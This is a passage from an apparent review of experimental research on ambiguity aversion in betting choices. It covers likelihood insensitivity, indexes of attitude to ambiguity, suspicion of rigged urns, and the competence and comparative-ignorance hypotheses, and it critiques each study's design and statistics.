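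Dropping people who don't care which bag they get is reasonable, because their choices only add noise, but the people dropped from the 10% loss treatment did seem to care. Of the 73 subjects in that treatment, 46 chose the ambiguous bag in the direct choice, and only 7 of those were among the 25 non-neutral subjects. So 39 of the 48 "neutral" subjects, or 81%, chose the ambiguous bag, compared with 43% to 52% of the dropped subjects in the other three treatments. Either many of the 48 had a mild liking for the ambiguous bag, too small to show up on the list, or they shared some habit for breaking ties. Either way, "people are ambiguity-averse about unlikely losses" doesn't describe this group. A minority was noticeably averse, and most of the others leaned slightly toward the ambiguous bag.

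The lists are also unbalanced. The list for 50% bets has five rows below 50% and three above, while the list for 10% bets has three rows below 10% and five above. The researchers skewed the lists deliberately, because earlier studies had found matching probabilities of around 0.3 for 50% bets and 0.2 for 10% bets, and they wanted those values well away from the ends. But a subject who switches at a random row outside the neutral zone has a 5 in 8 chance of landing below 50% on the first list and a 5 in 8 chance of landing above 10% on the second. That looks like ambiguity aversion for 50% gains, ambiguity seeking for 10% gains, and the reverse for losses, which is the fourfold pattern. Some of the 16 to 26 subjects were surely careless, so some of the pattern in the lists could come from their layout.

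The direct choices are better evidence, because subjects made them before seeing a list and a careless subject would choose each bag half the time. Among the non-neutral subjects, 4 of 26 and 7 of 25 chose the ambiguous bag in the two treatments where the pattern predicts aversion, and chance would rarely produce results that lopsided. The evidence for seeking is weaker. For 10% gains, 15 of 21 chose the ambiguous bag, which is significant only at the 10% level. For 50% losses, 11 of 17 did, which could easily be due to chance.

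Because each subject saw only one bet, the experiment also can't show that any one person has all four attitudes. The losses came out of money subjects had received minutes earlier, and losing that money may hurt less than losing their own.

In the last stage, subjects priced the bets with known odds. Their attitudes to risk followed the same fourfold pattern as their attitudes to ambiguity. They were risk averse for 50% gains and 10% losses, and risk seeking for 10% gains and 50% losses. But individual subjects' attitudes to risk and to ambiguity were not significantly correlated, which suggests that the two patterns don't reflect a single trait.

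### Bets that can end in a gain or a loss

Most real decisions can lead to a gain or a loss, but researchers had hardly studied ambiguity in bets of this kind before Kocher and colleagues ran their experiment. Because there was no established pattern, they used ambiguity aversion as their benchmark, but they found little of it.

When subjects had an even chance of winning or losing €10, only 34.2% chose the ambiguous bag, but the lists showed no significant leaning either way. When they had a 10% chance of losing €10 and a 90% chance of winning it, 58.0% chose the ambiguous bag, yet the lists showed ambiguity aversion. The choices and the lists matched only for the bet with a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing it, where both showed ambiguity seeking. In that bet, 67.1% chose the ambiguous bag, as did 11 of the 13 non-neutral subjects. It is the closest of the three to a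 lottery ticket, since the subject will probably lose and hopes that the unknown bag is full of the right colour.

### One line, four attitudes

A single habit would be enough to make people like ambiguity in two of the four cases and dislike it in the other two. They would do so if they treated unlikely ambiguous events as somewhat likelier than they believe them to be, and likely ones as somewhat less likely. Economists call this likelihood insensitivity, or a-insensitivity, because the person's matching probabilities change too little as the event becomes more likely.

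The non-neutral subjects in Kocher's experiment had a median matching probability of 0.15 for the 10% bets and 0.43 for the 50% bets, and the figures were the same for gains and losses. The straight line through those two points is

m(p) = 0.08 + 0.7p,

where p is the subject's own probability for the event and m the matching probability. A neutral person would have m(p) = p. Here m is above p for events less likely than about 27% and below p for events more likely than that.

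| Bet | p | m(p) | The subject treats the ambiguous bet like | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely gain | 0.10 | 0.15 | a known 15% chance of winning | seeking |
| Moderately likely gain | 0.50 | 0.43 | a known 43% chance of winning | averse |
| Unlikely loss | 0.10 | 0.15 | a known 15% chance of losing | averse |
| Moderately likely loss | 0.50 | 0.43 | a known 43% chance of losing | seeking |

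Subjects handle likelihood the same way for gains and losses. Their attitude to ambiguity reverses because they want a higher chance of winning but a lower chance of losing.

The line is only a rough description. It can't hold at the ends, where it would give an impossible event a matching probability of 0.08 and a certain one 0.78. Its slope also depends partly on the lists. On both lists, the median non-neutral answer was the first step outside the neutral zone, on the side with more rows, as it was for the mixed bets. A finer or more symmetrical list might give a different slope. The line also describes only the non-neutral minority, since most of Kocher's subjects were close to m(p) = p.

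### Two numbers for an attitude

A person with this line is ambiguity-averse on some bets and ambiguity-seeking on others, so one number can't describe their attitude to ambiguity. Baillon and colleagues use two numbers, which they can calculate without knowing the person's beliefs.

Their method needs three events, exactly one of which will happen. In their experiment the events concerned the Amsterdam stock index, which could fall by more than 0.2%, rise by more than 0.2% or stay in between. Subjects give a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, such as "it falls or stays in between". Write ms for the mean of the three single-event answers and mc for the mean of the three answers about pairs. The index of ambiguity aversion is

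b = 1 − mc − ms,

and the index of a-insensitivity is

a = 3 × (1/3 − (mc − ms)).

The three single events have probabilities that sum to 1, so their average is 1/3 whatever the person believes. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the average for the pairs is 2/3. A neutral person therefore has ms = 1/3 and mc = 2/3, which makes both indexes zero. Someone who values every event and every pair equally has mc = ms, so a takes its maximum value of 1.

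For the line m(p) = 0.08 + 0.7p,

- ms = 0.08 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.313
- mc = 0.08 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.547
- b = 1 − 0.547 − 0.313 = 0.14
- a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.233) = 0.30

The result is the same if the person thinks the three events are not equally likely. If the chances are 60%, 30% and 10% in their view, the single-event answers are 0.50, 0.29 and 0.15, which again average 0.313, and the answers for the pairs are 0.71, 0.57 and 0.36, which again average 0.547.

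The method therefore works for natural events as well as for urns. This person's positive b suggests aversion, yet they would choose an ambiguous 10% chance of a prize over a known 10% chance, and even over a known 14% chance. Baillon and colleagues make the general point that a prediction based only on b can have the wrong sign for unlikely events.

With a straight line, the two indexes also determine where the person changes from seeking to averse for gains. The switch comes at

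p* = (a − b) / 2a,

which is 0.16/0.60, or about 27%, in the example. It follows that a person is averse to 50% gains only if b is above zero, and seeking on 10% gains only if b is below 0.8a. The fourfold pattern needs both, which means some aversion but a good deal more insensitivity. A person with b = 0.14 and no insensitivity has m(p) = p − 0.07, and is averse to ambiguous gains at every likelihood.

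Baillon and his co-authors tested the indexes by putting some subjects under time pressure. They reasoned that a should reflect how well people understand a situation and b how much they like it. Time pressure raised a but did not change b.

### Three thousand Americans

*Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest test of likelihood insensitivity among these studies, which took place outside the laboratory. More than 3,000 members of the American Life Panel, a survey group that represents the US population, answered three questions. Each question offered a known box and an unknown box, both with 100 balls, and a $15 prize. The researchers found each matching probability by titration, in up to four rounds, and used the random incentive system, under which 1,590 people won money.

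In the question closest to Ellsberg's, the boxes held purple and orange balls, and purple won. Of the respondents, 51% were ambiguity averse, 12% neutral and 37% seeking. The neutral share isn't directly comparable with the 62.9% that Kocher and his co-authors found on a similar bet, because the Americans counted as neutral only if their matching probability was exactly 50%, while subjects in the German experiment could be nearly five points off. A neutral American who picked a box instead of ticking "indifferent" would probably have ended up slightly above or below 50% and been classified as seeking or averse. The split is still informative about direction, because the seeking share was much larger than Ellsberg's small minority.

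In the other two questions, the boxes held ten colours. When only purple won, an ambiguity-neutral person would have a matching probability of 10%. The median was 15%, the same as for the non-neutral Germans. When any colour except purple won, a neutral person's matching probability would be 90%. The average was 81.6%, and 56% of respondents were ambiguity averse. The line from the German data predicts 71% here, so these Americans were more sensitive to likelihood than that line implies.

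Dimmock and colleagues compared each person's answers to the 10% and 90% questions and classed 78% of people as insensitive. This improves on the German experiment because the same people answered at both ends of the scale. However, a neutral person can easily meet this test by accident, because mistakes have far more room to push answers above 10% than below it, and below 90% than above it. Someone who answers every question the same way also looks as insensitive as possible. The researchers added two check questions to catch inconsistent answers, and their estimates of how ambiguity aversion relates to owning shares grew considerably when they excluded the people who failed. Errors were therefore common enough to matter, and some of the 78% must be noise.

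Dimmock and colleagues found that people with higher insensitivity were more likely to have insurance, which would be unlikely if insensitivity were only noise. This fits the loss side of the fourfold pattern, since people insure against unlikely losses, which insensitive people overweight. By contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion was associated with a 1.6-percentage-point lower chance of owning shares, from a base of 23%, though the estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

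### Following the same person up the scale

The Zurich experiment by Burghart, Epper and Fehr, in which 120 of 203 participants had a constant attitude to ambiguity, covered much more of the probability scale than questions at 10% and 90% do. Each option guaranteed a minimum chance of 60 Swiss francs and a minimum chance of 20, and left the remaining probability open. For example, an option might guarantee 40% for each prize and leave 20% unassigned. In this case, a numbered ball determined the prize. Balls 1 to 40 paid 20 francs and balls 61 to 100 paid 60. Balls 41 to 60 paid 60 if their number was even, but nobody knew how many balls in that range had even numbers.

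In Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2020), in *The uncertainty triangle*, the value of such an option to a person with a constant attitude is

V = p60 + (1 − α)y,

where p60 is the guaranteed chance of the larger prize, y is the unassigned probability, and α is the share of y that the person writes off as lost. (The formula sets the utility of 60 francs at 1 and of 20 francs at 0.) If all the probability is unassigned, V is simply 1 − α, which is also the matching probability. The 120 participants fell into three groups, and α makes their attitudes easy to compare with other studies:

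| Share of the 120 | α | Matching probability for a wholly unknown bet |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 30% | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| 22% | 0.395 | 0.605 |

The results for the other 83 participants are the most relevant to insensitivity. The researchers let α vary with the chance of winning and found that it rose, meaning that these people disliked ambiguity more as the good outcome became likelier. In the earlier working paper, *The Ambiguity Triangle*, Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2015) estimated that 43% of the 83 were strongly seeking when the larger prize was unlikely and strongly averse when it was likely. In the published version, which uses a revised model, 62% went from seeking through neutral to averse as the chance of winning rose, and the other 38% were seeking at low and middling chances and neutral at high ones. Those groups of 43% and 62% make up about 18% and 25% of all participants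 in the experiment.

Carelessness can't explain much of this. For 198 of the 203 participants, nearly all choices fitted some stable set of preferences, so at most five of the 83 were erratic by that standard. The other 120 were classed as having a constant attitude if at least 20 of their 25 choices fitted one, so their attitudes could still have changed mildly with the odds. But when Burghart and colleagues fitted the more flexible model to this group, they found no significant change. In this experiment, then, insensitivity was a marked trait of a large minority, whereas most of the Americans showed it to some degree. The Zurich participants saw the guaranteed chances drawn on a screen, which may have helped them to keep track of likelihood.

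### Is insensitivity a matter of not knowing the odds?

One explanation for insensitivity is that people can't settle on a single probability for an ambiguous event and instead have a range in mind. The person in the earlier example behaves as if a "10%" event has a chance of anywhere from 7% to 37%, and a "50%" event anywhere from 35% to 65%. Being fairly pessimistic about gains, this person gives the bottom of each range a weight of 0.73 and the top a weight of 0.27. This yields 0.15 for the 10% event and 0.43 for the 50% event, the same values as the line gives. Even with this pessimism, the person overvalues the unlikely event, because a chance can't fall below zero, so most of the range lies above 10%.

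In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, Henkel (2023) tested this explanation with bets on the weather. Subjects at the University of Bonn bet on whether a given day would be noticeably colder than the day before, noticeably warmer or about the same. Henkel used the three events and their pairs to calculate a and b. Subjects also gave their best guess of each event's probability and used a slider to show how precise they thought it was, which produced a range. Henkel measured perceived ambiguity by the average width of these ranges. The analysis covered 113 subjects, after excluding some who repeatedly valued single events above the pairs that contained them and two who always bet on the weather.

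Subjects with wider ranges were more insensitive, with a correlation of 0.50 between the two measures. To see whether one caused the other, Henkel had the same subjects bet on the weather four days ahead and eight weeks ahead, when forecasts are of little use. With the longer wait, the average range widened from 0.27 to 0.45, and insensitivity, a, rose from 0.46 to 0.66 with one way of dividing up the temperatures and from 0.51 to 0.67 with another. On average, a rose by 0.43 in the quarter of cases where the range widened most and fell by 0.10 in the quarter where it widened least or narrowed.

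Uncertainty about the odds therefore probably makes people less sensitive to likelihood. Henkel didn't pay subjects for the ranges, but if they had moved the slider carelessly, the ranges would not have widened so reliably with the longer wait. A harder objection is that people may answer more erratically about a day eight weeks away, which would also push *a* towards 1. Henkel's correction for measurement error raises the correlation to between 0.51 and 0.63, but it doesn't show how much of *a* itself is noise.

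These subjects did not show the fourfold pattern. Their average b was between −0.11 and −0.14, so they were ambiguity seeking on average, and b barely changed with the date. With the first pair of averages (a = 0.46, b = −0.13), the formula for p* puts the switch from seeking to averse at 64%. A typical subject would have preferred betting on the weather to betting on known odds for a 50% gain as well as for a 10% one. The insensitivity found with chips in a bag also appeared with the weather, but the aversion to moderately likely gains did not.

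Perceived ambiguity can't fully explain insensitivity either. By itself it accounted for 24% of the variation in a, and stable differences between individuals accounted for another 39%. For b, stable differences accounted for 66% of the variation and perceived ambiguity for almost none.

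## Suspicion and the choice of winning colour

A subject who is neutral towards ambiguity may still avoid the unknown urn because they distrust the experimenter, who filled it, knows its contents and saves money whenever a subject loses.

Suppose the experimenter offers $10 for drawing a red ball from 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. The subject thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter left out the reds, and otherwise considers the two colours equally likely. They therefore put their chance of winning at 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, and should prefer any 100-ball urn known to contain more than 45 reds. The experimenter will record a premium of five percentage points for avoiding ambiguity, although this subject maximises subjective expected utility. If the suspicion is 20%, the premium is ten points. Moderate distrust could produce aversion of about the size that Camerer and Weber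 saw in MacCrimmon and Larsson's results.

Simple pessimism about the mix can't explain why people avoid the ambiguous urn for both colours, but suspicion can, because a suspicious subject's belief depends on which bet is offered. If the experimenter offers a bet on red, the subject has reason to think reds are scarce, and likewise for black. The subject can therefore put the chance of red at 40% when offered red and the chance of black at 40% when offered black without contradiction.

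Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, compares this suspicion to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", where buyers have good reason to be wary of sellers who know more about the car than they do. On this view, subjects bring a sensible habit from ordinary life into a laboratory where it may not apply. According to *Good luck, bad luck, and ambiguity aversion*, Frisch and Baron suggested in 1988 that people dislike missing information, especially if an opponent seems to have it.

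Charness and colleagues cite some direct evidence that subjects are wary. In a 2002 study by Frohlich and others, subjects who had to divide money with a stranger doubted what the experimenters told them. In a 2005 brain-imaging study, people facing ambiguous choices showed activity in the amygdala, a region associated with vigilance. The imaging result is weak support, since a plain dislike of unknown odds might produce the same activity.

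### Letting the subject pick the colour

The usual remedy is to let subjects choose the winning colour. If n of the 100 balls are red, a subject who tosses a fair coin to choose between red and black wins with probability

½ × n/100 + ½ × (100 − n)/100 = ½,

whatever n is. An experimenter who leaves out every red ball gains nothing against this subject. The protection fails only if the experimenter can change the urn after learning the colour.

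Subjects can also choose a colour before they know what it will be used for, as they did in Kocher's experiment. If different subjects choose different colours, no single bag can be short of all of them. Binmore and his co-authors instead tried to earn their subjects' trust by counting out and shuffling the cards in front of them.

Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, point out that letting subjects choose the winning colour may not remove suspicion, because the experimenter may know that most people pick red and put few reds in the urn. If 70 of 100 subjects choose red, the experimenter pays out 30 prizes with an urn that has no reds, compared with about 50 with an even mix. But a subject who realises this can pick black or toss a coin, and so has no reason to avoid the urn. The problem remains only for subjects who don't think that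 far, and there may be many of them.

### The same university with a fixed colour

Charness and colleagues suspected that free choice of colour was one reason for the low rate of ambiguity aversion among their 272 students. To check, they recruited another 132 students at Santa Barbara and removed that choice. The bets used a sack of 36 chips, of which 11, 12 or 13 were red. In the first round, students chose between red and blue in each of the three cases. The experimenters drew one of the cases and a chip, paid $10 to those who had bet on the right colour, and then repeated this with red against green.

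Students counted as ambiguity-averse if they chose red in all three rows, and as ambiguity-neutral if they bet against red at 11 chips and on red at 13.

| Attitude | Free choice (272 students) | Red or blue (132 students) | Red or green (same 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 8.1% | 23.5% | 24.2% |
| Neutral | 60.2% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Seeking | 11.8% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Incoherent | 19.5% | 18.9% | 14.4% |

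(The published counts for the last column add up to 133, so one of them must be off by one.)

Aversion was about three times as common with a fixed colour, and a gap that large between groups of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The averse share was the same in both rounds, but individual students were less consistent. Only 25 students (19%) were averse in both rounds, 53 were neutral in both and 7 were seeking in both. The other 47 (36%) were incoherent or changed category. Of these, 25 were incoherent in the first round. The remaining 22 began with a clear attitude but did not show it again minutes later, and they make up about a fifth of the 107 students who began with one. Charness and his co-authors warn that an attitude inferred from one set of choices may owe a lot to chance.

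Chance also explains some of the gap between the two experiments. A student who guesses in all three rows of the fixed-colour sheet has a 1 in 8 chance of looking averse, compared with about 1 in 100 for a guesser with the six envelopes. Half of the guessers on the fixed-colour sheet look incoherent, so the 25 incoherent students in the first round suggest about 50 guessers, six of whom would have looked averse. Subtracting those six from the averse group lowers its share from 23.5% to about 19%, the same as the share who were averse twice. A fairer comparison is therefore 19% with the fixed-colour sheet against 8% with the six envelopes.

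Beliefs about the mix of colours can't explain the choices of those 19%. An ambiguity-neutral student who thought blue was scarce would have bet on red in the first round, but would then have preferred green to red in the second when 11 chips were red. Either suspicion or real aversion to ambiguity could explain their choices.

The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because a free choice of colour removes suspicion and also lets students remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin between green and blue. With 11 red chips, a student who must bet on blue has a chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 25 in 36. Someone who trusts the experimenter completely but dislikes unknown odds could therefore be ambiguity-neutral with the envelopes and ambiguity-averse with the sack.

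The two designs also differed in smaller ways. Students with a free choice had two ambiguous colours to pick from and those in the control had one, so a careless student was more likely to pick red in the control. The researchers also ran the control later, in separate sessions, and don't report assigning students to the two designs at random.

Even with a fixed colour, half of these students were ambiguity-neutral and only a quarter were averse. The new experiment was meant to reproduce the older findings, but it did not produce Ellsberg's ambiguity-averse majority. Who chooses the colour can therefore explain only part of the disagreement between the Santa Barbara results and the rest of the literature.

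### Hinting that the urn might be rigged

If suspicion drives ambiguity aversion, drawing attention to possible deceit should change how people choose. In *Is luck on my side?*, Pulford (2009) gave 112 participants two slightly different versions of Ellsberg's urn choice. In one, the instructions made clear that chance had determined the number of balls. In the other, participants could suspect that the experimenter had rigged the urn. Pulford also measured their optimism with a standard questionnaire.

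Pulford found that highly optimistic people were significantly less ambiguity-averse than others when they knew that the mix was random. The difference was smaller when rigging was possible, presumably because people have less reason for hope if an opponent may have set the odds. However, the more optimistic participants also differed in how much they trusted the experimenter, so some of the effect of optimism may have been an effect of trust. The result shows that suspicion interferes with other influences on the choice, but not that it causes most ambiguity aversion.

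### Urns that other participants fill

Chen removed the experimenter's advantage by letting participants create the ambiguity for one another. In the first experiment, run in Zurich with 418 participants in 16 sessions, each participant sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. This choice did not affect the sender's earnings. A participant's "symbol coin" then landed on whichever symbol most of the others had sent, so nobody, including the experimenter, knew the result in advance.

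Participants stated a value for each of four bets, one on each side of an ordinary coin and one on each of the two symbols. They received the bet they valued most, which paid €4 if it won. An ambiguity-averse person should choose the ordinary coin, and an ambiguity-neutral person who thinks the symbols equally likely should be indifferent between all four bets.

Chen reports a stronger preference for the ambiguous bets in 14 of the 16 sessions. Across all sessions, about 78% of participants ended up with a bet on a symbol, compared with the 50% expected from random picking.

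In the second experiment, participants chose a bet directly. The others' symbols went into a virtual urn as balls, and the computer drew one ball instead of following the majority. Across the five sessions, about 60% of the 146 participants bet on a symbol, with the share ranging from 50% to 68% between sessions. Indifferent people picking at random would be unlikely to produce that total, but the preference was much weaker than in the first experiment.

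Beliefs about the other participants probably explain both the preference and the drop. Suppose you think that each of 27 other people has a 60% chance of sending the heart. A bet on the heart then has a 60% chance of winning with the urn and about an 85% chance with majority rule, because a small lean in individual choices makes a majority for the heart much more likely. Either way, an ambiguity-neutral person should prefer betting on the heart to betting on a fair coin. Choices did lean towards one symbol, and in one session 21 of 26 participants sent the same one. Participants also tended to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, as if they expected others to share their taste.

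These experiments don't show that people like ambiguity for its own sake, and Chen doesn't claim that they do. Chen suggests that participants were either neutral, or slightly averse but thought the symbols gave them better odds. Chen also concludes that very few people, if any, are averse to an economically meaningful extent. This conclusion is too strong, since the 40% who took the coin in the second experiment could include many averse people. Chen ran no comparison sessions in which the experimenter filled the urn, so we can't tell how the same participants would have behaved under that usual disadvantage. In the first experiment, a computer tossed the ordinary coin, and a suspicious participant might have trusted it less than the symbols.

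### Four ways to fill an urn

Li, Fairley and Fenneman ran the comparison that Chen's design lacked. They surveyed 69 experiments published since 2013 and found four ways of producing an ambiguous urn. They then tried each on a separate group of between 54 and 64 students at two Dutch universities, 233 in all:

- An experimenter filled the urns and gave no further information.
- Two randomly chosen participants filled them, without knowing the task, and then went home.
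- A participant drew numbers from envelopes to determine the mix.
- A participant took the mix from the decimals of current temperatures in cities such as Sydney and Warsaw.

Every student picked a winning colour before the tasks began. They then filled in three lists of 20 choices, for ambiguous events with neutral probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and could win €15. The researchers fitted a straight line to each student's three matching probabilities and used it to calculate indexes of ambiguity aversion (b) and insensitivity (a).

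| Who or what set the mix | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 0.102 | 0.288 |
| Other participants | 0.114 | 0.257 |
| Numbers from envelopes | 0.092 | 0.225 |
| City temperatures | 0.066 | 0.255 |

All eight averages were significantly above zero, and neither index differed significantly between the groups. If distrust of the experimenter were the main cause of aversion, b should have been clearly highest in the first group, but it was slightly higher when other participants had filled the urns.

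Li and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the four methods interchangeably, and recommend the first because it is the simplest. But each group had fewer than 65 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and the lowest b is not much more than half the highest. More importantly, subjects in every group chose their own winning colour. The experiment tests whether the method matters once subjects have that protection, and can't show what happens when the experimenter names the colour.

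The remaining aversion also varied between events. For the 50% event, the average matching probability was between 46% and 49%, so the students gave up only one to four percentage points to avoid the unknown mix. For the 90% event, it was between 72% and 76%. The choice list for the 90% event ran from 60% to 98%, with 15 rows below 90% and only four above, so careless answers would mostly have looked like ambiguity aversion. The values of b may therefore overstate how much these students disliked ambiguity.

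### Aversion without a reason for distrust

Other attempts to rule out suspicion have given mixed results. Chen describes a 2015 experiment by Oechssler and Roomets in which balls bounced down a slope studded with nails into bags, and the numbers in the bags determined the urn's contents. Volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing why. Most subjects were still averse, at about the same rate as when the experimenters might have had a motive to cheat. Chen objects that the subjects were told the aim was to make the bag unpredictable, which may have hinted that they should avoid it. But in a 2020 experiment by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, fellow subjects filled the urn and aversion disappeared.

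Andersson, Castillo and Wengström (2024), in *The Virtual Bingo Blower*, simulated a machine that tosses coloured balls around in full view but too fast to count. In their online experiment, people were about as averse to betting on this machine as on natural events, which no experimenter controls.

Letting subjects choose the winning colour does not eliminate ambiguity aversion. About half of the subjects were averse in an experiment that gave them this choice and paid them for a single decision. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports that teaching people about the paradox made them less averse, but some aversion remained.

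A bet that no rigging can spoil gives a more direct test. Jabarian (2022) used two urns of red and blue balls, one with 50 of each and one with an unknown mix. The subject wins if two balls drawn from the same urn, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same colour. If the share of red is p, the chance of winning is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 50% when p is one half and higher for every other value. With 30 reds in 100 it is 58%, and with no reds it is 100%. An experimenter who wants to save money can do no better than to copy the known urn, so even the most suspicious subject should accept the unknown one. Many people still preferred the known urn. Few subjects would work out the formula for themselves, which makes confusion an obvious explanation, but Jabarian's design included checks on understanding, and confusion did not account for all of the aversion.

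## Comparison, knowledge and experience

Many people gladly bet on football teams, shares and elections without knowing the odds. This would be hard to explain if people disliked unknown probabilities in themselves. Psychologists have tried to explain it by what bettors know, or feel they know, about the event.

The competence hypothesis holds that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a topic they understand, even if the other has exactly known odds. The comparative ignorance hypothesis holds that people find a vague bet less attractive when they compare it with a clearer one, or compare themselves with someone who knows more. Sampling differs from both because it provides evidence about the odds. After watching ten draws from an urn, people may choose differently simply because their beliefs about its contents have changed.

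### Betting on what you know

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, gave 55 students general-knowledge questions with four possible answers each. The students picked an answer and rated their confidence in it, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on drawing a winning chip from a bag of 100, where the number of winning chips matched their stated confidence. About half the students played ten of their choices for $1.50 each, and the others took part for course credit.

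Someone who dislikes ambiguity should always bet on the chips rather than on their own answer, because the chance of winning with the chips is known exactly and the chance of being right is not. The students tended to choose the chips when they were unsure and their own answer when their confidence was above about 65%. Paid students bet on their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. For unpaid students, the figures were 22% and 69%. In a follow-up, students still chose their own answer in 70% of choices on the high-confidence questions when the chips offered a chance of winning six percentage points higher.

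This is the opposite of what likelihood insensitivity predicts, since an insensitive person likes ambiguity when a win is unlikely. But in a quiz, low confidence and ignorance go together. To pull them apart, Heath and Tversky asked 108 students about 12 future events, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. A film enthusiast may know the field well and still give the favourite only a 30% chance. The students preferred their own prediction to a matched chance bet in these shares of cases:

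| Student's stated chance of being right | Little knowledge of the topic | Good knowledge of the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 36% | 61% |
| 50% or more | 58% | 69% |

The knowledgeable students backed their long shots, and the others mostly didn't.

The same pattern appeared outside the quiz. At the 1988 Republican convention in New Orleans, 100 volunteers estimated George Bush's chances in 13 states, and 70% would rather bet on their prediction for their home state than on a matched lottery. Students who predicted football games every week for five weeks were also more willing to bet on their own predictions for games they felt they knew about. In football, bets on their own judgement would have won 64% of the time, against 73% for the matched lotteries.

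For the most tightly controlled of these experiments, Heath and Tversky screened 110 students and selected 23 who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. Each made 40 predictions under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on chips. The strong subject came first in 192 of 345 rankings, and the weak subject came last on average, just behind the chips. Bets on chips would have won 69% of the time, and bets on the strong subject only 60%.

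Heath and Tversky explain this by credit and blame. Experts can take credit for a win and call a loss an upset, while a novice's win looks like luck and a novice's loss looks like ignorance. A bet on chips brings little credit or blame, so its appeal falls in between. Everyone is a novice about the unknown urn, because its contents are a fact that the bettor could in principle know but doesn't.

Heath and Tversky (1991) picked a stock at random from the *Wall Street Journal* and offered subjects a $5 bet on whether its price would go up or down tomorrow, or on whether it had gone up or down yesterday, without looking it up. Of 184 people, 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Ambiguity can't account for this preference, because the odds are no clearer for one bet than for the other, but other people already know what the price did yesterday. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*,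 Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) build this into a theory in which people dislike betting when they feel relatively ignorant, but only to the extent that the uncertainty seems knowable rather than random.

Most tests of the competence hypothesis did not rule out that people who bet on their own skill or judgement also feel they control the outcome. Klein, Cerully, Monin and Moore (2010) eliminated this confound in three experiments and found that competence and ambiguity aversion had independent effects, so feeling competent can outweigh a dislike of ambiguity without removing it. When the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about their own ability, participants preferred a chance bet with known odds to a bet on their ability.

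### One bag or two

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) attributed ambiguity aversion to the comparison between clear and vague bets rather than to the bettor. They divided 141 Stanford undergraduates into three groups and asked what they would hypothetically pay for a ticket worth $100 if a chip drawn from a bag matched the colour they had chosen. One group priced a bag with 50 red and 50 black chips, another priced a bag with an unknown mix, and the third priced both.

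The groups that saw only one bag were willing to pay about the same, on average $17.94 for the known mix and $18.42 for the unknown one. The students who saw both were willing to pay $24.34 for the known mix and $14.85 for the unknown one. Seeing the two together raised the price of the known bag by $6.40 and lowered the price of the unknown one by $3.57, so more of the gap came from a liking for the known bag than from a dislike of the unknown one. A second study with real money gave similar results.

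Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, ran similar experiments. Like Fox and Tversky, they found a larger gap between the prices of known and unknown bets when the same people priced both, but the gap did not disappear when different people priced them. They call the complete disappearance that Fox and Tversky found "fragile".

Other studies found even less support for comparative ignorance. Dolan and Jones (2002), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, had 93 subjects price £10 bets across a range of probabilities, with the known and unknown versions shown either side by side or separately. Their results did not support the hypothesis, though with only 93 people split into three groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, reported results that directly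 contradicted it. They asked 97 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University for the most they would pay to win $55 if a chip was black. Students who were asked about the known bag first offered $15.33 on average, and those who were asked about the unknown bag first offered $5.42. In a second pair of groups, which answered a slightly shorter questionnaire, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40.

Later questions described a chip that might come from either bag, with stated chances. The average prices from the first pair of groups line up well:

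| Chance that the chip comes from the known bag | Starting point of the group | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Known bag | $15.33 |
| 80% | Unknown bag | $13.33 |
| 20% | Known bag | $6.75 |
| 0% | Unknown bag | $5.42 |

Two groups of students, neither of which saw the other's first question, priced the bags almost as if they were using the same scale, with prices falling a little for each increase in ambiguity. The second pair of groups followed this pattern less closely. Still, the prices are hard to explain if ambiguity matters only when people compare bags that differ in it.

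Part of the conflict may arise because Fox and Tversky's students chose their winning colour, while Arlo-Costa and Helzner's could win only on black. A student who saw only the unknown bag could therefore suspect that it held few black chips and value it less, even without a known bag for comparison. The researchers also gave each class a single version of the questionnaire, so some of the gap could be due to differences between classes.

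Sampling error may explain some of the rest. If prices in Fox and Tversky's groups varied as much, relative to their average, as Arlo-Costa and Helzner's prices for the known bag, the difference between two groups of about 47 has a margin of error of roughly $4.50 either way. Fox and Tversky's result for separate pricing is then compatible with a true gap of about $4 in favour of the known bag, less than half the $9.49 they found in joint pricing. A gap that is smaller in separate pricing but still present would match Chow and Sarin's result.

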